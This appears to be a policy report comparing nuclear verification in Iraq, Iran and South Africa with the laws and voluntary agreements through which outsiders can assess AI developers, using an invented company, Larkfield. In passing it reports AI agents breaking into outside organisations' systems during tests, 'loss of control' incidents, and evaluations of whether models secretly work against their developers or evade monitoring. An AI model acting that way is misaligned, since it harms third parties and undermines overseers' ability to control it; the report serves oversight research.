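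UNMOVIC also had to look for new programmes that Iraq might have started while the inspectors were away. Governments passed on reports of truck-mounted biological factories and underground laboratories. UNMOVIC could not question the original sources of the truck reports, and its inspections found no banned chemical or biological activity from those years. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that his teams had so far found no underground production or storage. He also said, according to the Acronym Institute's text of the speech, that he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors.

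The IAEA had no unresolved disarmament issues with Iraq's nuclear programme as of December 1998, and by March 2003 it had found no evidence that the programme had revived. The Arms Control Association noted that UNSCOM had a much harder time accounting for past weapons than the IAEA did. UNMOVIC was still preparing to work through its list of unresolved issues when the war began. The Acronym Institute dates UNMOVIC's draft work programme to 17 March, three days before the invasion.

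### Iran's past nuclear work

Iran allowed IAEA inspectors into its declared plants but denied ever having worked on a weapon. For 2010 the IAEA concluded that Iran's declared nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities, but was "unable to conclude" the same about all its nuclear material. In 2011 the agency published a long list of activities that might have been connected with a weapon, based partly on documents from other governments.

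In July 2015, on the day Iran and six world powers reached their nuclear deal, Iran and the IAEA signed a timetable for settling these questions, with the Director General to give the Board of Governors a final assessment by mid-December. Inspectors compared Iran's answers with the documents, satellite images, interviews and samples. At Parchin, a military site where the agency suspected Iran had carried out explosives tests, Iran said the building in question had been used to store chemicals. The IAEA found that the images and samples did not support this. It also said that Iran's extensive work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened there.

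In December 2015 the IAEA reported its findings on Iran with different degrees of confidence. It assessed that Iran had carried out a range of activities relevant to a bomb as a "coordinated effort" before the end of 2003, and some activities afterwards. It judged that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills and capabilities. It had "no credible indications" of such activities after 2009, or that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with them. On 15 December the IAEA's Board closed its consideration of the matter, which removed an obstacle to the nuclear deal, although some of Iran's answers remained unconvincing.

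In 2018 Israel removed an archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and inspectors later found uranium particles at places that Iran had never declared. This new evidence reopened the Iranian case. According to NTI's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020), the product of a Russian-American expert dialogue, the agency may use information from governments to plan its work but bases its conclusions on its own findings. The particles were therefore important, because they gave the agency its own evidence to set beside documents supplied by one of Iran's enemies.

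In November 2024 the Board asked for a comprehensive report, which the Director General delivered on 31 May 2025. The IAEA concluded that three undeclared locations had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. This went further than the 2015 assessment. The agency also concluded that Iran had kept unknown nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at one of the sites until 2018, but the agency could not say where it had gone. It had no credible indications that a similar programme was continuing, though it expressed serious concern about Iran's growing stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Iran rejected the findings.

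On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined the attack later that month. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, said soon after the war began that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Iran suspended cooperation in July and later let inspectors return to some undamaged sites. UN sanctions came back into force in September. Before the war, the dispute was mainly about undeclared work two decades earlier, but by the end of the year it also covered some of Iran's declared material.

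### Gaps, breaches and decisions

Larkfield, the invented AI developer, has not explained its use of 25,000 chips. Assessors should report this as an unexplained amount, like Iraq's anthrax, along with the explanations they have ruled out and the records that would settle the question. To report a breach, they would need a rule and evidence that Larkfield had broken it. UNMOVIC had both for Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile, which had flown 183 km in tests, exceeding the 150 km limit. Iraq began destroying the missiles under supervision within weeks of the finding.

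This distinction could reward a company for losing its records, because a gap in them would never count as a breach. Assessors can reduce the problem by making record-keeping a separate duty. Larkfield would then be at fault for missing logs, whatever the chips had been doing. Iraq likewise committed a breach when it secretly destroyed weapons in 1991, because the Security Council had required it to destroy them under supervision.

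Cooperation is useful mainly for the evidence it produces. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, who worked on the South African case, wrote that the case required broad cooperation over closed plants and old operating records. But a cooperative government may still be hiding something. In 1992 the IAEA reported that South Africa had given access to every place the team asked to see, while the government was concealing its former weapons programme. The government finished destroying most of the programme's classified papers on 23 March 1993, the day before it publicly disclosed the programme. Iraq, by contrast, obstructed inspectors for years but turned out to have no stockpile. An assessor should therefore record what Larkfield opened, refused or delayed, and give little weight to how helpful its staff seemed.

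Governments, not inspectors, decide how to respond to a finding of non-compliance. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, describe how the agency's statute divides the work. Inspectors determine whether a State has complied, and the Director General reports any failure to the Board. If the Board agrees, it calls on the State to correct the failure and informs the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Governments considered their own interests when the Board voted on Iran in 2015 and 2025, as they were entitled to do. The separation is imperfect because inspectors know how governments may use a phrase such as "strong presumption". Assessors of an AI company could guard against this influence by defining the terms they will use to express confidence before they start work, when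 nobody yet knows which result will be convenient.

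## What the law can compel a developer to disclose

No law in force gives outsiders the right to assess an AI developer as a whole. Several laws entitle someone to part of the evidence, but they differ in what they cover, who receives the information and whether anyone checks it. Some impose a standing duty on the developer to report, whether or not anyone asks. Others let an agency demand information, which helps only if the agency knows what to ask for.

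| Power | Compute | Models | Plans | Who receives it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification duty | Training compute of one large model | The model's existence | Runs that the developer knows will cross the threshold | European Commission | Commission, if it chooses |
| EU technical documentation | FLOP, training time and energy for each model | Design, data and test results | Very little | EU AI Office, on request | AI Office, if it chooses |
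| EU requests and evaluations | Whatever bears on compliance | The same, plus access to the model and its code | Whatever bears on compliance | Commission and its experts | Commission and its experts |
| US reporting duty of 2023 (revoked) | Large clusters and their locations | Security and safety tests of large models | Planned training runs | Commerce Department | Nobody routinely |
| US Federal Trade Commission orders | Records relevant to an inquiry | Records relevant to an inquiry | Records relevant to an inquiry | The FTC | FTC staff |
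| US securities law | Spending and major contracts | Mainly products on sale | Strategy and purchase commitments | The public | Accountants, for the annual accounts |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Almost nothing | Released models and some risks of internal use | Safety policies | The public and a state office | Nobody routinely |

### Notification and documentation in the European Union

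The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP to train it. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. *Recital 112* of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, explains that developers can know a model will qualify before they finish training it because they allocate compute well in advance.

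The run of 10,000 chips for ninety days, estimated earlier at about $3\times10^{25}$ FLOP, would cross the European threshold after 29 days. The company would know this when it reserved the chips for that long, so the two-week notification period could end before training began. According to PPC Land, the notification must include the estimated amount of compute and the method of calculation. It would therefore give an assessor a dated statement of intent, with a figure that later evidence can confirm or contradict.

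The duty has a large gap, though, because it applies only to models placed on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these can include a model that the company uses only internally, if the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Larkfield would probably have to notify the Commission if it used an internal model to answer its customers' questions, but if it used the model only to design experiments, its lawyers could argue that the duty did not apply. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act.

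A notification is also only a declaration, and the Commission may classify a model that nobody notified only if it finds out about the model. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, describes how to estimate training compute from either the hardware or the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model. It also discusses how hard it is to verify training runs, especially undeclared ones.

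Every provider of a general-purpose model must also keep more detailed technical documentation, although some open-source models are exempt. Prighter's *Annex XI*, a copy of the Act's list of what this documentation must contain, includes the model's architecture, the source of its training data, the FLOP used, the training time and the energy consumed. For models with systemic risk, the developer must add its test methods and results. Comparing these figures can expose an error. If each of the 10,000 chips draws one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, ninety days of training uses about 22 gigawatt-hours. A declared 60 gigawatt-hours would suggest that the run used more chips than the developer stated, or that the figure covers other work.

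But the documentation describes one model at a time. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, sees the documentation only on request, so even a good document may go unread.

The AI Office receives some information through the Code of Practice without having to request it. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes the code as a voluntary tool, written by independent experts, that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Signatories to its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, explaining what the model can do, which risks they found and why they consider those risks acceptable. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their existing models have reached, which is about as close as the European system comes to regularly collecting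 developers' plans.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, and Meta declined. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) points out that such a company can also expect more requests for information.

### The Commission's first demands

*Article 91* allows the European Commission to request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Before then it relied on developers to cooperate voluntarily, and The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported in May that the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about one powerful model without gaining access to it.

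The AI Office sent its first requests for information within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August, so the earlier date is more likely. Mondaq describes one set of requests about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

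The Commission did not at first name the recipients of its requests. In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Agents built on the two companies' models had broken into outside organisations during tests that summer. The companies had volunteered documents about these incidents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered such incidents. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing companies' replies, and Arab48 notes that a request does not establish a breach. The subjects of the requests reported so far do not include a company's total compute or future training runs.

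These requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request about certain AI systems under the Act, but may be fined if it answers and misleads the Commission. Article 91 contains no such exception for general-purpose models. Under it, the developer "shall supply" the information, and the European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine for failing to comply. On that wording, the requests were binding despite their title, though a company could contest this in court.

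If the developer's answers are inadequate, *Article 92* lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. The Commission can also use this power to investigate a systemic risk without first suspecting a breach. Of the powers in the table, this is the strongest check on models, because experts can compare what the developer wrote with what the model does. But neither article lets the Commission enter a data centre to count chips, and an evaluation of one model will not reveal another that the company never mentioned.

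Enforcement also depends on staff and on fines large enough to matter. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph thinks the unit responsible for the riskiest models is small for its task, and cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so a fine in 2026 could have reached about $138 million. The company took in nearly that much each day between April and June 2026. The maximum based on 2026 revenue will be at least $1 billion, but a fast-growing developer's maximum fine will still be based on the previous year, when the company was much smaller.

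### The American reporting duty that ended in 2025

The United States came closest to compelling disclosure of both compute and plans. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. The order required companies developing the largest models to report their current and planned training, how they protected the finished models from theft, and their safety test results. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

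The order covered training runs above $10^{26}$ operations, with a lower limit for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also covered clusters in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum above $10^{20}$ operations a second. Larkfield's 60,000 chips, at $10^{15}$ operations a second each, would reach only $6\times10^{19}$, so it would not have had to report them even if it had kept them all in one building. But at 40 per cent of full speed, the same chips would complete a run of $10^{26}$ operations in 48 days. Larkfield would have had to report a plan for such a run, and Commerce Department officials could then have asked which chips it intended to use.

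In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made this reporting quarterly. Companies would have reported training runs and clusters above the thresholds, including those planned for the following six months, and would have had 30 days to answer the Bureau's questions. Officials could have compared what a company planned in one quarter with what it reported doing in the next, much as nuclear inspectors compare successive declarations.

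The proposal relied on written answers, although the Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect premises and records. Critics objected that a law about defence production was a poor basis for permanent supervision of commercial research. Supporters could reply that the government had long used the same law to survey industries important to defence. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Bureau had adopted the rule. The White House accord that leading developers signed in September 2026 is voluntary and does not restore the duty to report.

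### What the Federal Trade Commission can demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer protection and competition law. In an investigation it can demand documents, written answers and testimony. Section 6(b) of its founding statute also lets it order companies to file reports for a general study, even if it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law.

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its power to compel information from Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. A year later, its staff published a report describing how cloud companies' investments in AI developers came with commitments to buy the investor's computing services. The FTC has therefore compelled disclosure of information about compute contracts, though its purpose was to study competition.

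In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide probe of AI developers, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The FTC could in principle use such a probe to obtain records of chip allocations, test results and internal plans. The probe's purpose still affects what the FTC has reason to request, because the agency looks for unfair or deceptive conduct and harm to competition. If Larkfield told customers that it had no model stronger than those on sale, records of an internal model would be relevant to whether it had deceived them. The FTC would have a weaker reason to request those records if Larkfield had said nothing on the subject.

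### What Anthropic's prospectus revealed

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must publish a prospectus as part of a registration statement called Form S-1. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft. The public version followed on 26 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. OpenAI has also filed confidentially but has postponed its listing until 2027, so there is no public OpenAI prospectus to compare with Anthropic's.

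Anthropic's IPO filing gives a rare view of how a leading developer divides its compute spending. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of this, or 27 per cent, down from 44 per cent a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

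One innocent explanation for Larkfield's chips is that customers' use of a popular model had filled them. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, yet most of its compute spending still went to things other than serving customers. Fast-growing sales are therefore weak evidence that customers use most of a developer's chips.

An assessor would still want to divide the $5.93 billion, which combines the training of new models with the internal use of existing ones. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the allocation, and it gives no breakdown by type of chip and no total in gigawatts. To convert the dollars into chips, the assessor has to assume a price. At $2 an hour per chip, the money would pay for about 680,000 chips running throughout the half-year, but at $4 it would pay for only about 340,000.

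The prospectus is more informative about future capacity. Reuters saw the confidential draft, and its report, carried by CNA as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, lists the commitments by supplier. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $111.1 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31.4 billion with Microsoft. It also had $161.2 billion of equipment leases related to Broadcom, a chip designer. Together these make $413.7 billion, about 80 per cent of the $518 billion total, and Anthropic must pay nearly all of it whether or not it uses the capacity. Most of the rest was an agreement with xAI worth up to $84.5 billion, most of which could be cancelled at 90 days' notice.

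Later totals are higher and hard to compare because they do not all count the same things. IBTimes UK reports that the aggregate figure was redacted in the public filing in October, and that MarketWatch estimated a total of up to $807 billion by combining firm commitments with possible spending. In November, Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gave a total of $900.9 billion for long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing. That figure apparently comes from an amended filing, and about half of it falls due by the end of 2030. An assessor should compare individual contracts, including their dates and cancellation terms, instead of the totals.

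A binding contract is better evidence of a plan than a speech, since dropping it costs money. It shows how much capacity a company expects to have, but the reader has to turn to the description of strategy to learn much about what the company will do with it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this. Larkfield's chief executive made a similar announcement about automating research, but without a prospectus to support it.

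Prospectuses are also biased. The company wants investors to believe it will grow, while its lawyers want to warn them about everything that might go wrong. Mint counts 88 risk factors over 93 pages. The first is that Anthropic's models may behave in unintended or harmful ways. Such a warning protects the company in a lawsuit and is not an estimate of how likely the harm is. Accountants audit the annual accounts but do not test claims about model behaviour.

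Investors can sue over a false statement or a missing fact if it was "material", meaning important to a reasonable investor. That gives the company a strong reason to report its finances accurately. A dangerous research model with no effect on revenue might never meet this standard, or the company might disclose it only through a general warning.

Other companies' filings can help fill gaps in a developer's disclosures. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that a competitor's S-1 had disclosed Anthropic's largest known contract before Anthropic's own filing became public. If Larkfield's landlord or chip supplier were publicly traded, its reports might mention a deal that Larkfield had left out.

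### State laws and audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, these larger developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

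This requirement reaches further inside a company than the European duty to notify, because it applies even if nobody outside uses the model. But the state receives only a summary of the developer's own assessment. The summary does not have to list the internal models or state how much compute they use, and the law does not provide for routine audits. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

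New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar in design. It requires large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither state asks for an inventory of chips or a list of planned training runs.

The audits under Illinois's SB 315 would begin in 2028. How useful they are to an assessor will depend on whether the auditors can choose which records to examine. If auditors see only records the developer has prepared, they can check whether a safety policy exists and whether the paperwork matches it, but they may miss a project the policy doesn't cover.

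Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with who should check AI systems, but as introduced, neither would have required a developer to hire an auditor or open its records to one. SB 813 proposed letting private bodies recognised by the state certify AI models, with some legal protection for developers that took part. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors.

### Employees as a source

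Most of these powers work only when someone already knows what to ask for. An employee who has worked on an unlisted training run can tell a regulator that it exists, and the regulator can then ask for the records.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, and large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. A data-centre engineer might know more about where the chips are but fall outside this group. California's general whistleblower law may still protect the engineer if the report concerns a breach of law.

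Mätzler notes that the AI Office now has its own whistleblower tool. US securities law offers another route, since the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay people whose information leads to large penalties. An engineer who knew that a prospectus had misdescribed the company's compute contracts could report this to the Commission.

Regulators should treat employees' reports as they would a tip from another government, because an employee may be mistaken or resentful, or know only part of a project. The most useful reports name something investigators can check, such as a job number or a building. If an employee said that Larkfield was training a model under a particular project name, the AI Office could request the logs for that project instead of asking whether Larkfield had anything else to declare.

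### Secrecy, privilege and borders

Developers often object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. In Europe, this objection mainly affects who may see the information. It is a much weaker reason to refuse the Commission. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a system in which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality. Under the rules set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, authorities must protect trade secrets and source code, request only strictly necessary data, and delete it once they no longer need it.

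The deletion rule makes sense for security, but it could make it harder to assess a developer as a whole. Inspectors in South Africa relied on records from the mid-1970s to reconstruct what the plants had produced. An AI regulator that deleted last year's figures could not compare them with a developer's new account of the same training run. SB 53 handles a similar problem differently. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe the nature of the redaction and keep the original for five years.

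Lawyer-client confidentiality is a narrower obstacle. If Larkfield asked outside lawyers to investigate an incident, it could probably withhold their advice from the FTC, but it could not withhold the underlying logs just because it had sent the lawyers copies. In EU competition cases, the Court of Justice has held that the protection does not extend to a company's in-house lawyers, but it is not yet clear whether the same rule applies under the AI Act. Regulators can avoid much of the argument by asking for original records rather than the lawyers' report.

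Some projects stay below the compute thresholds. At 40 per cent of full speed, Larkfield's 25,000 unexplained chips would pass the European threshold in 12 days but would need 116 days to reach the American states' threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. A developer with efficient enough methods could train a capable model below either threshold. The Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it has to learn of the model first.

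European rules apply to foreign companies that sell in the EU, and Arab48 reports that Chinese firms were among those questioned in 2026. A foreign developer that keeps its strongest model in its home country and offers nothing in Europe has no comparable duty there. American securities law similarly applies only to companies that seek money from American investors.

Even the information that governments do collect may never be combined. The Commission might know about Larkfield's next training run, California might hold a summary of its internal risks, and the FTC might have its cloud contracts. Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only under suitable confidentiality arrangements. The FTC may share material with other law enforcement agencies under certain conditions, but cannot simply pass it to an independent assessor. California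 exempts the internal-risk summaries from its public records law. The quickest way for an assessor to get all this information is to ask Larkfield for copies of everything it has filed, though Larkfield may refuse.

### The facts that remain out of reach

No current law requires a developer to declare all its compute and what each part is for. Anthropic's prospectus comes closest to such a declaration, but it groups training, research and internal use together and measures them in dollars. The FTC could order a fuller account in a suitable inquiry, and the Commission could do so if it needed one to assess compliance. Neither collects such accounts routinely, so Larkfield could go years without having to explain what 25,000 of its chips are for.

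Developers also have no general duty to list their internal models. A model used only for research may fall outside the European duty to notify, and California's summaries cover the risks a developer has assessed, not every model it runs. Developers have to disclose even less about their plans. A developer may have to disclose a large training run or a major purchase, but not its timetable for automating research or the permissions it plans to give an internal model next month.

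Even an agency that asked the right question could not learn some facts. A company cannot produce logs it never kept, and the European documentation rules require records of models but not of how the company used each chip. No power now in use lets an AI regulator search undeclared buildings for chips. The Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete answer, but it first needs evidence from another source that something is missing.

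## What developers disclose by agreement, and on what terms

A company can choose to show assessors records that no regulator has asked for. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside researchers work on their premises. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. The evaluator's agreement with the company determines what they may access, whom they may question and what they may publish.

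### Reasons to agree and reasons to refuse

Outside tests protect a company against its own blind spots and give others more reason to trust its safety claims, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). For example, CNA reported that after two outside researchers tested how OpenAI monitors its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, the company told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. OpenAI needed that trust more after July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

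Outside review may also help developers avoid stricter rules. AI companies present it as a way to make the technology safer without slowing it down, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. In late September, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The one-page agreement, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, includes independent evaluation as one of its four measures but doesn't specify how the reviews should work, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. When OpenAI named its assessors in November, it presented their work as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four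 firms*. Because the accord sets no minimum terms, a company could make the same claim for almost any outside review.

The strongest reason to refuse is that assessors often need the information a company most wants to protect. An unusual training method may both give a company a commercial advantage and cause its model to behave badly. The two people who described the negotiations to Reuters said the companies feared that evaluators would take such secrets to rivals. The Indian Express links the argument over secrecy to the companies' hopes of selling shares at trillion-dollar valuations. A damaging report could lower the price of those shares, though some investors might pay more for a company whose claims outsiders had checked.

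Liability also deters disclosure. ITPro reported in November that California had sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". An assessor's account of such incidents could help the other side in a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers have reason to limit what assessors see and write down.

### Access to a model and access to a company

Until 2026, outside testers mostly tested particular models remotely. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given testers early versions of o3 and the final release candidates. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under similar conditions in June 2026. METR could send the model questions through an online interface and read its raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement,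 and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) offers a vocabulary for comparing such arrangements by the access to the model, information about it, and time that testers get. With black-box access, testers can only send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability of each possible next word. White-box access lets testers examine everything inside the model and retrain it. The time allowed ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days.

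They combine these into three access levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update;
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a significant jump in ability;
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change in ability or a release decision that depends on the result.

The EU's Code of Practice asks its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock, Tlaie and their co-authors believe their levels of access match the code's three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods.

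Deeper access mainly reduces false negatives, where a model has a dangerous ability and the testers miss it. A model may fail a test because it cannot do the task or because it refuses to, and its chain of thought can help testers tell which. More time also reduces false negatives, because testers with only a few days cannot repair a faulty test and run it again. Two organisations had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

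But the three levels describe access to one model. Even AL3 access to the flagship of Larkfield, the invented developer, would not reveal a stronger internal model. To find one, assessors would need broad access to the company, including its job records, internal documents and staff. Employee-like access is meant to provide this.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level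 access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute them as long as it does not reveal the withheld information. Reports differ on three of these categories. NDTV says METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, while UA.News and a shorter Reuters report carried by CNA treat them as grounds for redaction. An assessor can check Anthropic's claims about its architecture only if it can see that information, even if it cannot publish it.

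METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they may challenge.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider access afterwards. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is to work on model evaluations and adversarial testing. Anthropic announced Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September, but Faculty's access and reporting rules were still to be settled at that point.

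The comparison with the company's risk teams also limits METR's access. If those teams cannot see purchase contracts or the records of which project used which chips, METR has no claim to see them either. An agreement for assessing the whole developer would be stronger if it named such records, as Brundage and colleagues propose for their audits.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei's proposal by pledging that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, each covering its own subject.

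Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. The team will test four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, the team can examine selected models, including unreleased ones, along with training data, monitoring systems and behaviour that the monitors flagged.

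METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

Transluce, another research laboratory, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave after training. According to thezvi, it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A second assessment, planned for early 2027 and lasting about eight weeks, would also cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. Of the four agreements, this one comes closest to covering the company's plans.

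Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its staff will monitor training runs and help find faults. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them.

The next table compares the two longest-running kinds of access with the pilot that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, carried out at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August.

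| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Two researchers for three weeks |
| Systems | Close to those open to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Internal code and documentation |
| Interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as to colleagues | Staff approved by OpenAI | Some technical staff |
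| Right to publish | No approval needed | Two reports, with a special rule for what employees say | A broad summary; only OpenAI received the 61-page report |
| Redaction right | Narrow categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Sensitive information |
| Disclosing redactions | METR may dispute them in public | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions | Not independently |

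The last row affects how much a reader can learn from a favourable report. In the earlier nuclear example, a year without findings lowered the chance of a hidden plant from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent when inspectors would have detected one 80 per cent of the time. Suppose that the same figures apply to serious hidden problems at AI developers, but that a company can remove half of the bad findings without readers knowing. The chance of a problem after a clean report becomes

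$$\frac{0.1\times(0.2+0.8\times0.5)}{0.1\times(0.2+0.8\times0.5)+0.9}\approx 0.06,$$

nearly three times as high. If assessors can disclose that something is missing, readers no longer mistake a censored report for a clean one. In a review of an Anthropic risk report in March, METR (2026) went further. It read the full text and then told the public whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons for each kind of redaction.

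### What employees tell an assessor

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that Larkfield's 25,000 unexplained chips are training an internal model. Under Apollo's rule, the assessor could publish this after finding the training logs or after Larkfield confirmed it. Otherwise, the assessor could report only that Larkfield had declined to confirm something important. The rule protects Larkfield against an engineer who is mistaken or knows only part of a project. But it also gives Larkfield a reason to refuse to confirm a claim whenever the assessor can't see the logs, so the rule's value depends on how much else the assessor can access.

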